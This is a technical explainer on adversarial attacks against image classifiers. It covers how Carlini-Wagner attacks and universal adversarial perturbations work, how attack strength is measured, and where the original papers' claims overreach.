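# Carlini-Wagner attacks and universal adversarial perturbations: how strong they are and what their strength depends on

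## What it means to call an attack strong

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that will make a neural network mislabel one particular image. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single fixed change that alters the label a network gives to most images. Reviewers of the field often rank these two attacks as the strongest, as Akhtar and Mian did in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

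Whether Carlini-Wagner attacks or universal adversarial perturbations count as strong depends on the measure. Researchers use at least six, and a method that leads on one can trail on another.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes in an image and returns a label. The image enters the network as a list of numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1, with one number per pixel for a greyscale picture and three for a colour one. The network's layers turn that list into one score per class, called a logit. A final function, softmax, raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. This gives positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. For example, logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for "cat", "dog" and "ship" become roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The label is the class with the highest score.

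To make the model classify this cat as a dog, an attacker has to close a gap of 1.0 between the cat and dog logits. Some attacks, including the Carlini-Wagner attack, reduce that gap directly, using an objective called a margin loss.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made barely visible changes to a set of unrelated photographs, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labeled all of them "ostrich". Random noise is far less effective. When they added so much noise to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, that a person could hardly read the digits, a classifier still got 51% of them right. With adversarial changes less than a tenth as large, it got none right.

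### How large is a small change?

Most work measures the size of a perturbation with one of three norms. The L0 norm counts the altered pixels, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value.

Which of two changes to an image is smaller can depend on the norm used to measure them. Suppose an image has three grey pixels with values 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90, and an attacker changes them to 0.20, 0.80 and 0.50. The changes are 0, +0.3 and −0.4, so the L0 size is 2, the L2 size is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the L-infinity size is 0.4. A second attacker shifts every pixel by 0.3, to 0.50, 0.80 and 0.60. This change is larger in L0 (3) and L2 (about 0.52) but smaller in L-infinity (0.3). No norm is obviously the right one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, accept that none matches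 human perception perfectly, and they built a separate attack for each of the three.

### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradients, which measure how each output would shift if each pixel changed a little. A black-box attacker does not know the parameters and can at most send in images and read the output, which may be a full set of probabilities or only a label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises evaluators to assume a white-box attacker, a rule borrowed from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the whole system except for a small, replaceable key. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker, but the reverse does not hold.

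A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack can produce any wrong label, which is easier because the nearest class will do. The choice of target strongly affects the reported numbers. When Carlini and Wagner tested one version of their L2 attack on MNIST, the average change was 1.94 for the easiest target for each image, 3.47 for a random target and 6.03 for the hardest. A reader who compares a targeted result from one paper with an untargeted result from another could mistake the effect of the target for a difference between methods.

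### The attacks that came before

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest L2 change to an image that would make the model give it a chosen label, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They solved this problem approximately with box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine. They used it to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the model's loss (its training error) for the chosen label, and searched for a suitable weight.

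That was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, which computes a single gradient and moves every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and J the loss. For logistic regression, a simple linear model, this step is the most damaging one possible within an L-infinity limit of ε, but for a deep network it only roughly approximates the most damaging step. Its speed made adversarial training practical, in which a model trains on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Such training reduced one network's error on fast-gradient-sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

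Kurakin and colleagues then replaced the single step with many smaller ones, bringing the image back within the limit whenever a step exceeded it. This iterated form is nearly identical to projected gradient descent, or PGD, which adds a random starting point. The saliency-map attack of Papernot and colleagues works in the L0 norm. It uses gradients to find the pixels that most influence the chosen label and alters a few at a time until the label changes or it reaches the limit on altered pixels. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the boundaries between classes as flat, steps towards the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. It is untargeted, and Carlini and Wagner say it finds closer adversarial examples than L-BFGS does.

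### Six measures of strength

L-BFGS and DeepFool are minimum-norm attacks, which seek the smallest change that causes misclassification. The natural way to score them is by the mean or median size of the changes they find. This score is of little use for comparing attacks unless they succeed on every image, or at least on the same images. For example, Carlini and Wagner tried several versions of their attack on the hardest targets. One version succeeded on every image, with a mean L2 change of 6.03. Another had a mean of 2.93, but it succeeded on only 18% of the images, and the mean left out the failures.

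Fast gradient sign and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, which seek misclassification with a change no larger than a set limit. They are scored by the share of images on which they succeed. Researchers often report robust accuracy instead, which is the share of images the model still classifies correctly under attack. A common budget for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, is an L-infinity change of 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-step scale of a digital image. A result at that budget does not show how well the attack would do at half or double it.

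Universal perturbations need a different score because the same perturbation is applied to every image. Akhtar and Mian call a perturbation v of size at most ξ universal if the probability that C(x) ≠ C(x + v) is at least δ, where C(x) is the label the model gives to a randomly drawn image x. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes. It is not quite an error rate, because it includes label changes on images the model had already misclassified, even when the new label is correct. "Universal" refers only to images, so a universal perturbation does not necessarily work on other models.

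Some researchers care most about success on defended models, which have been modified to resist attack. A defence can make the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, which is known as gradient masking. A standard attack then fails where a better-designed one would succeed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore recommends adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. A ranking of off-the-shelf attacks may not be very informative on this measure. Carlini and colleagues state that "there is no universally strongest attack", because each one rests on assumptions about the model, and the best attack on one model may do badly on another.

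Transferability is the ability of an adversarial example made on one model to fool another. Attackers without access to the target model often have to rely on it. Searching for the smallest change can make examples transfer less well. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits on a simple linear classifier with an average change of 0.062 per pixel, and five other models misclassified between 2% and 23% of them. Digits made on a more heavily constrained linear classifier needed an average change of 0.14, and the other models misclassified between 34% and 76% of them. Because the source models also differed, the size of the change is probably only part of the explanation. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing transfer with examples that the source model misclassifies with high confidence, which usually requires a larger change than reaching the nearest decision boundary.

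The last measure is how much computation the attack needs, in seconds or in passes through the network. An attack fast enough for testing a few hundred images may be too slow for a training loop that needs fresh examples at every step.

An invented example shows how easily the ranking of two attacks can flip. Attacks A and B both succeed on the same five images. The smallest changes A finds are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.09 and 0.12. B finds 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.05, in the same image order.

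| Measure | Attack A | Attack B | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change | 0.050 | 0.040 | B |
| Median change | 0.02 | 0.04 | A |
| Success within a budget of 0.02 | 60% | 0% | A |
| Success within a budget of 0.05 | 60% | 100% | B |
| Seconds per image | 2 | 60 | A |

Attacks can change rank depending on what is measured, so the inventors of two attacks could each publish an accurate table in which their own method wins. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran 102 attack implementations under a common limit on passes through the network and scored each by how close it came to the smallest changes that any of them had found, with 100 as a perfect score. On CIFAR-10 in the L-infinity norm, fast gradient sign scored 62.9 and took 7.9 seconds, while APGD, an automated form of PGD, scored 97.5 and took 711.5 seconds. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) found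 that most papers, by contrast, used different datasets and models, which made their methods very hard to compare.

### Why a failed attack proves so little

For any image, there is some smallest change that would make the model misclassify it. If an attack succeeds with a change of size 0.04, that size is an upper bound on the minimum, and a smaller change might also work. A failed attack doesn't establish any bound, because it may have missed an adversarial example.

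In the invented figures, an evaluator who ran only Attack A, with a budget of 0.05, would report a robust accuracy of 40%, because A fails on two of the five images. Attack B breaks both of those images within the same budget, so the true robust accuracy is zero. On the other three images, A found smaller changes than B. Taking the smaller change for each image gives a mean of 0.026, well below the mean for either attack alone, and the true mean may be lower still.

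In principle, one could instead prove a lower bound by showing that no change below a certain size can work. Carlini and Wagner call that approach sound but much harder. The smallest change that works usually can't be found exactly, because a deep network's loss, as a function of the image, has many local minima, and an optimiser can settle in one that isn't the lowest. Random testing is no substitute, since, as Carlini and colleagues point out, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

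The resulting errors can be large. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compares a heavy version of PGD with a newer attack on the same adversarially trained MNIST model, and the two estimates of robust accuracy differ by more than 22 percentage points. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) documents failed gradient-based attacks on seven published defences, most of which had originally been evaluated incorrectly for robustness.

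Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a way to test the attack itself. Around a given image, they sample some points well inside the attack's budget and others exactly at its edge. They then replace only the last layer of the defended network with a new one, trained to tell the two groups apart without error. Every point at the edge is now an adversarial example by construction, so an attack that finds none must be too weak. Running a random search on the same modified network shows how hard the test is. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test. A failure means that the evaluation gives no reason to trust the defence, not that the defence is necessarily bad. However, all 11 of these defences have been broken, nine by other researchers before the test and the remaining two by Zimmermann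 and colleagues using stronger attacks.

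## How the Carlini-Wagner attack works and what its first experiments measured

Carlini and Wagner built their attack on gradient descent, the step-by-step method also used to train neural networks. Most of their design choices turn the search for the smallest change into a problem that gradient descent handles well.

### From a condition to a penalty

Call the image x, the change δ and the chosen label t. The attacker's problem is to

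minimise D(x, x + δ)

such that C(x + δ) = t, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

where D is the distance in one of the three norms and C(x + δ) is the label the model gives to the changed image. The condition on the label is the hard part. A label stays constant on one side of a decision boundary and jumps at the boundary itself, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. An image halfway to becoming a "dog" still has the label "cat".

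Carlini and Wagner replaced this condition with a function f that is positive while the model gives some other label and falls to zero or below once it gives t. They then added f to the quantity to minimise, with a positive constant c as its weight:

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

The older L-BFGS attack had the same general form. Its penalty was typically cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the chosen label.

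A linear example shows what c does. Suppose the target's logit is 5 below the leading logit, and each unit of L2 change in the best direction closes the gap by 2. The smallest change that works is then 5/2 = 2.5. Let r be the size of the change, and let f be the remaining gap, which stays at zero once the gap has closed. For r up to 2.5, the attack minimises

r² + c(5 − 2r)

The derivative is 2r − 2c, so the minimum is at r = c when c is below 2.5. With c = 1 the attack stops at r = 1, which leaves a gap of 3, so the image keeps its label. With c = 2 a gap of 1 remains. At c = 2.5 the change reaches the boundary. Any larger c gives the same answer, because past the boundary f is zero and the objective is just r².

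This depends on f stopping at zero. If f kept falling past the boundary, the minimum would stay at r = c, so a c of 10 would produce a change of length 10, four times as long as necessary.

On a real network, too large a c can make the attack find a larger change than necessary, even when f stops at zero. The example has a single direction and a constant slope, but a real image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and the logits change nonlinearly with them. With a large c, the first steps of gradient descent follow the direction in which f falls fastest and hardly depend on the distance term. They can move the image across a distant part of the boundary, where the optimiser settles in a local minimum. Carlini and Wagner tried values of c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded. Above 1 it always succeeded, but it found larger changes.

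Carlini and Wagner therefore use the smallest c that works, which they find by binary search. In the linear example, a search between 0 and 10 would try 5, which works, then 2.5, which also works, then 1.25, which fails, then 1.875. Twenty trials would narrow the range to about 0.00001, but each trial requires a complete run of gradient descent. The smallest c that works does not always give the best result. In 70% of cases, the change it produced was within 5% of the best that any c gave, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

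### Seven candidates for the penalty

Many functions could serve as f, and Carlini and Wagner tested seven of them on 1,000 random instances. For each instance, they searched for c in 20 steps, running 10,000 iterations of gradient descent at each step. The figures below are L2 changes on MNIST from the March 2017 revision of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016). The ordering was the same on CIFAR-10. "Gap" means the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score.

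| Loss | What the attack reduces | Mean change, random target | Success | Mean change, hardest target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | Cross-entropy for the target | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 | 100% |
| f2 | Gap in probabilities, stopping at zero | 3.22 | 44% | 2.93 | 18% |
| f3 | Gap in probabilities, smoothed | 3.47 | 44% | 3.09 | 17% |
| f4 | Shortfall of the target's probability below 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% | 3.55 | 24% |
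| f5 | A logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 | 100% |
| f6 | Gap in logits, stopping at zero | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 | 100% |
| f7 | Gap in logits, smoothed | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 | 100% |

The losses f2, f3 and f4 all work directly on probabilities. Their mean changes are low, but these means exclude failed attacks. Both losses that work on logits succeeded every time, and f6 gave the smallest changes of any loss that always succeeded.

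The softmax function causes this. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial example and found that the target's logit changed almost linearly along the way (correlation above 0.9). Softmax turns this nearly linear change into an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat around the original image and steep near the boundary. A value of c large enough to start moving the image on the flat part is therefore far too large on the steep part.

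The linear example shows this on a small scale. With two classes, a logit gap of 5 and f4 as the penalty, the target's probability starts at 0.0067 and barely rises at first. A c of about 10 would be enough for the last stretch before the boundary, but gradient descent from the original image stalls unless c is above about 28. With the logit gap as the penalty, a c of 2.5 is enough from start to boundary. The mismatch was much worse on the real networks, where the average gradient was about one millionth at the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example, and f4 needed an average c of a million.

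### Was cross-entropy really the worst?

Carlini and Wagner say that cross-entropy is the worst of the seven losses and that the best and worst differ by about a factor of three, but their own figures don't fit this very well. In the revised comparison, cross-entropy succeeded on every image, with changes 25% to 29% larger than those from f6. The closest match to a factor of three is between f4 and f6 on the easiest targets, with means of 6.52 and 2.18, under a different method of keeping pixels in range. The claim was already in the first version, from August 2016, where cross-entropy gave changes about 1.8 times as large as the best loss did.

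The explanation also changed between the versions. In the 2016 version, the seven losses were untargeted, so the attack pushed down the probability of the correct label. Cross-entropy has no limit in that direction, much like the penalty in the linear example that keeps falling past the boundary. The attack can therefore always improve its score by moving farther away, and it ends up with confident but distant adversarial examples.

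The 2017 losses were targeted, and Carlini and Wagner blamed the flat part of the softmax curve instead. That explanation works for f4 but not for cross-entropy, whose logarithm cancels the flattening. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit is the target's probability minus 1, which is close to −1 when the probability is close to zero. A more likely reason is that cross-entropy keeps falling after the label has changed, so some of the optimization goes into moving the input past the boundary.

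Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, also admits that two of the paper's loss formulas are wrong. He says that rescaling by a constant fixes them and that the final attack uses neither, but that the other losses may have worked better because of these mistakes. He doesn't name the two formulas, but they are probably f1 and f5. As printed, minimising f1 would lower the target's probability, and f5 takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. The obvious fix for f5 makes it equal to cross-entropy minus a constant. Gradient descent would then treat f1 and f5 identically, yet their means on random targets were 4.35 and 3.58. The experiment is good evidence for using logits instead of raw probabilities, but much weaker evidence against cross-entropy.

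### The margin loss and its confidence setting

The final attack uses a slightly modified f6:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here x′ is the changed image, Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i, and κ (kappa) is a number the attacker chooses. The expression before −κ is the logit gap, so f is a margin loss. For the earlier cat image, with "dog" as the target, f starts at 1.0. If a change brings the cat logit to 1.4 and the dog logit to 1.6, the gap becomes −0.2 and the model classifies the image as "dog".

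With κ = 0, the loss stops falling once the target class's logit equals the highest other logit. With a larger κ, it keeps falling until the target's logit is higher by κ. In the linear example, κ = 3 requires the gap to fall from 5 to −3, not just to 0, so the input has to change by 4 instead of 2.5. The required c also rises from 2.5 to 4.

Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero when they measured the size of their changes, since any higher value would have made the results look worse. However, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, points out that at κ = 0 a slight further change to the image may undo the misclassification. In *l0_attack.py*, part of the code that accompanies the paper, Carlini (2016) avoids an exact tie by requiring a lead of 0.01. A high κ helps examples transfer to other models.

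The same code stops with an error if the model's outputs all lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, because such outputs are almost certainly probabilities and the attack needs logits.

### Keeping the image valid

Gradient descent can easily push a pixel below 0 or above 1. L-BFGS has a built-in way to enforce such limits, but most optimisers do not, so Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to keep pixels in that range.

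Projected gradient descent takes a step and then moves any out-of-range pixel back to the nearest limit. This can disrupt optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, because the next step starts from a different image than the one they computed. Clipped gradient descent lets the stored value go out of range but clips it to the limit before passing it to the network. A pixel with a stored value of 1.4 then counts as 1, and moving it to 1.3 doesn't change the network's output. The penalty therefore has no slope there, and the pixel can get stuck.

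The remedy they chose was a change of variables. The attack adjusts a new number w for each pixel and computes the pixel's value as

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel always lies between 0 and 1, and gradient descent can change w freely without producing an invalid image. A w of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, a w of 1 gives 0.88, and a w of 3 gives 0.998. A completely black or white pixel would need an infinite w, so the attack scales the pixel values very slightly to keep w finite.

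With f6, projection produced changes about 2% smaller on average than the tanh change of variables that the attack uses, while clipping produced noticeably larger ones. The mean change on random targets was 3.41 with projection, 3.47 with tanh and 4.11 with clipping. On the hardest targets, the means were 5.89, 6.03 and 7.50.

With all of these parts in place, the L2 attack searches for the w that solves

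minimise ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

Carlini and Wagner minimised the objective with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable using its recent gradients. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions, but Adam was much faster. In 92% of cases, it came within 5% of the optimum in 1,000 iterations. They still ran 10,000 iterations for each of 20 values of c, a total of 200,000 gradient steps for one image and one target.

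Because a single gradient descent run can end in a poor local minimum, the attack also starts from several random points in a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the size of the smallest successful change found so far. In the first version of the paper, the extra starting points reduced the size of the changes by 12% on average.

The last step is rounding. An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so neighbouring values are about 0.004 apart on the 0-to-1 scale. If the attack changes a pixel by 0.001, rounding removes that change. Rounding hardly affects a fast-gradient-sign attack that changes every pixel by 0.1, but it can undo an attack built from very small changes. When rounding weakens an example, Carlini and Wagner search for a nearby valid image by altering one pixel value at a time. They report that this search never failed, and their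 success rates count only examples that still work after rounding.

### Changing as few pixels as possible

The L2 attack works because its distance term has a useful slope everywhere except at the original image. The L0 norm, which counts altered pixels, has no useful slope. Shrinking one pixel's change from 0.10 to 0.05 leaves the count the same. The count drops only when the change reaches exactly zero, so it can't guide gradient descent toward smaller changes.

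Carlini and Wagner get around this by running the L2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels:

1. Let the L2 attack change any pixel, and find an adversarial example.
2. Estimate how much each pixel's change contributes to the result, by multiplying the size of the change by the gradient of f at that pixel.
3. Return the pixel that contributes least to its original value and freeze it there.
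4. Run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution.
5. Stop when the L2 attack fails, and keep the last example that worked.

Multiplying by the gradient matters because a large change to a pixel can contribute little to the attack. Suppose three pixels have changed by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, and the gradients there have sizes 0.1, 2.0 and 1.0. The contributions are 0.04, 0.2 and 0.2, so the attack freezes the first pixel, even though it changed the most. Freezing the pixel with the smallest change is simpler, but it altered 1.5 times as many pixels.

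The saliency-map attack adds pixels to the set it changes, while Carlini and Wagner's attack removes them. In the first version of their paper, Carlini and Wagner argued that removing pixels is easier because a complete adversarial example already contains information about which of its pixels are useless. Their attack never unfreezes a pixel, so its final set may not be the smallest possible.

The search for c is also cruder here than in the L2 attack. It begins with a very small value and doubles it until the attack succeeds. As a further shortcut, Carlini's code freezes several pixels per round. The number depends on how many pixels have changed, and is at most three when 100 have changed.

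### Limiting the largest change

The L-infinity norm has a slope only for the pixel with the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the norm penalises only the first. The next step might reduce that change to 0.49 while f pushes the other up to 0.50, and the step after that can reverse the two. Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent oscillated in this way and gave very poor results.

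Their solution is to penalise every change above a threshold τ (tau):

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(δᵢ − τ, 0)

where δᵢ stands for the size of the change to pixel i. With τ at 0.45, changes of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10 bring penalties of 0.05, 0.04 and 0, so the attack pushes both large changes down together. The threshold starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the solution it has. When it can no longer stay below τ, it stops. Getting from 1 down to 0.013, a typical result on CIFAR-10, takes about 41 reductions. The 10% steps also mean that the final answer can be somewhat larger than necessary.

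### The first results

Carlini and Wagner tested the three attacks on undefended models for three datasets. The small networks they trained for MNIST and CIFAR-10 reached 99.5% and 80% accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 models of the time reached 95%, but Carlini and Wagner copied their network designs from the work on defensive distillation, a defence they wanted to test. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used Inception v3, a pre-trained network whose five most likely labels included the right one 96% of the time.

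They attacked 1,000 images from each dataset. The gradient-sign attacks normally work within a fixed budget, so they searched for the smallest budget that succeeded on each image, which allowed all the attacks to be compared by the size of the change. The table gives the mean size in each attack's own norm, again excluding failures, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%. "Easiest" means the wrong label that was easiest to reach for each image, and the saliency-map row shows the better result from two versions of the attack in each column.

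| Attack | MNIST, easiest | MNIST, random | CIFAR-10, easiest | CIFAR-10, random | ImageNet, untargeted | ImageNet, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 5.9 | 13 | 48 | 410 |
| Saliency map (L0) | 17 | 45 | 20 | 58 | (0%) | (0%) |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| DeepFool (L2) | 2.11 | – | 0.85 | – | 0.91 | – |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
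| Iterated gradient sign (L-infinity) | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.01 (99%) |
| Fast gradient sign (L-infinity) | 0.22 | 0.26 (42%) | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.004 | 0.064 (2%) |

All three Carlini-Wagner attacks succeeded on every image, even with the hardest target classes. How much they improved on earlier attacks depended heavily on the norm.

The improvement in L0 was large. The saliency-map attack altered two to three times as many pixels as the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, and more than three to six times as many on CIFAR-10 once the hardest targets are included. The saliency-map attack examines pairs of pixel values, which would take about 69 billion operations per step on an Inception image. Carlini and Wagner could not run it in that form on ImageNet and recorded this as failure, so its success rate of zero there is not evidence that it searched and found nothing.

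In L2, DeepFool's changes were 5 times as large as the Carlini-Wagner attack's on CIFAR-10, almost 3 times as large on ImageNet, and only about 1.6 times as large on MNIST. The comparison slightly favours the Carlini-Wagner attack, because on MNIST and CIFAR-10 it was run separately for each of the nine wrong labels and only the best result counted, while DeepFool moves towards whichever boundary it estimates to be nearest.

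The paper's main claim is that its L0 and L2 attacks find changes 2 to 10 times smaller than those found by the best earlier methods. The L2 results in the first version, which used L-BFGS for comparison, match this claim. The mean change found by L-BFGS was 2.1 times as large as the L2 attack's on MNIST, 10 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 times as large on ImageNet, and L-BFGS failed on nearly a fifth of the images in the last two datasets. The revised version kept the claim, although it replaced L-BFGS with DeepFool and the L2 attack's advantage shrank.

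In L-infinity, the Carlini-Wagner attack and iterated gradient sign performed similarly overall. The Carlini-Wagner changes were slightly smaller on MNIST, and the two attacks tied on untargeted ImageNet. On the easiest CIFAR-10 targets, iterated gradient sign did better, with a mean change of 0.0078 against 0.0092. This contradicts Carlini and Wagner's statement that their attacks found closer adversarial examples for every norm and dataset, although they also call the L-infinity results "comparable in quality to prior work". Their attack had a clear lead only on targeted ImageNet attacks. When the target was the least likely label, its mean change was 0.01, while iterated gradient sign averaged 0.03 and failed on 2% of the images.

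Carlini and Wagner highlight their ImageNet result that they could give an image any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. Flipping that bit changes a value by 1/255, or about 0.004. The mean change was also 0.004 for untargeted attacks, but it was 0.006 for random targets and 0.01 for the least likely targets. Giving an image an arbitrary label therefore took a larger change on average, so the claim can hold only for some images.

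Comparing columns across datasets can also mislead, because the images differ in size. On random targets, the L0 attack changed 410 pixels on ImageNet and 16 on MNIST, but an Inception input image has 114 times as many pixels as an MNIST digit. The attack therefore changed about 0.5% of the pixels on ImageNet and 2% on MNIST.

A smaller experiment shows how a weak attack can give a wrong impression of a model. Papernot and colleagues had used their saliency-map attack to alter a completely black image until the network classified it as each digit. A person could recognise the digit in the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5, which might suggest that the network had learned what those digits look like. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own attacks, much smaller changes were enough, and none of the digits was recognisable.

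### What the attack cost

The improved attacks needed more computation. Carlini and Wagner estimate that their L2 and L-infinity attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than iterated gradient sign. Their L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than a saliency-map attack that they had already made considerably faster. They chose not to publish exact times because some of their code ran hundreds of images at once on a graphics processor and some ran one at a time. No attack took more than a few minutes per image.

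An attack that takes a few minutes is fast enough to fool a model once, but far too slow for adversarial training. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) still described the Carlini-Wagner attack as the state of the art for small L2 changes, and gave its many iterations as the reason for developing a faster one.

Looking back, Carlini thinks the attack was too complicated. He recalls that Adam, the 10,000 iterations, the binary search and the tanh variable each improved the results by about 5%, but together they made the attack slow and hard to understand. In his view, plain gradient descent would have been good enough, and PGD, which came soon afterwards, was better because it was simpler. He thinks it was right to insist on gradient descent when other researchers were designing elaborate special-purpose attacks. The 2017 figures compare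 the attack only with methods published between 2014 and 2016, on undefended networks.

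## How a universal perturbation is computed and how often it fools a model

An attacker can compute a universal perturbation in advance and then add it to each image, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack computes a new perturbation every time. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) introduced the idea and an algorithm for computing such perturbations, which they tested on six ImageNet classifiers.

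### The definition

Let k(x) be the label the model gives to image x. A universal perturbation v has to meet two conditions:

‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition limits the size of v to ξ (xi) in the chosen norm, usually L2 or L-infinity. The second sets a minimum fooling rate of 1 − δ for images drawn at random from some source, such as natural photographs. Here δ is the share of images that may keep their labels. In the Carlini-Wagner formulas, δ is a change to an image. With δ = 0.2, v has to change at least 80% of labels. Akhtar and Mian's version of the definition uses δ for the fooling rate itself.

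The attacker chooses both numbers, so the same v can count as universal at δ = 0.3 but not at δ = 0.1. Any v within the limit qualifies, even if a smaller one would also work, which makes this a fixed-budget attack.

### The algorithm

The attacker collects a set of sample images, sets v to zero and goes through the images one at a time:

1. Add v to the image. If this already changes the label, move on to the next image.
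2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that would push the image, with v already added, across a decision boundary.
3. Add this extra change to v.
4. If v is now over the limit, replace it with the nearest point within the limit.
5. After the last image, measure the fooling rate on the whole set. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise go through the set again.

Step 2 uses DeepFool, so the algorithm runs a minimum-norm attack inside a fixed-budget one. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) starts from the case where every class score is a linear function of the pixels. The distance to the boundary with another class is then the gap between the two scores, divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. Suppose the current label's score is 3 above the score for "dog" and 2 above the score for "ship", and the gradient differences have lengths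 2 and 1 respectively. The "dog" boundary is 1.5 away and the "ship" boundary is 2 away, so DeepFool takes the shortest path to the "dog" boundary, at right angles to it, even though "ship" has the higher score.

In a real network the scores are not linear, so DeepFool recomputes the gradients after each move. It often ends up exactly on the boundary, so it lengthens the final change by 2% to cross it. It usually finds very small changes, but isn't guaranteed to find the smallest.

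The projection in step 4 depends on the norm. In L2, it shrinks v without changing its direction, so a limit of 2.5 turns (3, 4) into (1.5, 2). In L-infinity, it clips each value separately, so a limit of 3 turns (3, 4) into (3, 3). In both cases, the algorithm measures the extra change in step 2 by its L2 length, so under an L-infinity limit it takes the shortest L2 step and then clips the result.

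### An example with two images

Suppose an image has only two pixels, so the perturbation v is a pair of numbers, and the decision boundaries are straight lines. Adding v fools the model on image A when v·(1, 0) is at least 1, and on image B when v·(0.6, 0.8) is at least 1. These products measure how far v moves each image toward its decision boundary. The L2 norm of v can be at most 1.3.

The perturbation v starts at zero, and the smallest change that fools A is (1, 0). With v = (1, 0), the product for B is 0.6, which is 0.4 too low. The smallest change that makes up the difference is 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.24, 0.32), which brings v to (1.24, 0.32). Its length is 1.28, so it needs no projection. The products are now 1.24 for A and exactly 1 for B, so a single pass fools both images.

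A shorter v, (1, 0.5), with a length of 1.12, would also have fooled the model on both images. The result depends on the order of the images as well, and if the algorithm takes B first, it ends at (1, 0.8). On GoogLeNet, one of the six networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the sample images five times and got five perturbations that pointed in very different directions. The normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles.

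With a limit of 1.2, the same algorithm never finds a perturbation that fools the model on both images, although (1, 0.5) does so and is well within the limit. The first pass again reaches (1.24, 0.32), but the projection shrinks it to about (1.16, 0.30), and the product for B drops to 0.94. Each further pass pushes v towards B's boundary before the projection pulls it back a little. The shortfall goes from 0.063 to 0.040 to 0.026 but never reaches zero, even with DeepFool's extra 2%.

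Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, point out that the outer loop is not guaranteed to converge, so practical code needs a second stopping rule. The implementation in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library for testing models, also stops after a maximum number of iterations and lets the user replace DeepFool with another untargeted attack.

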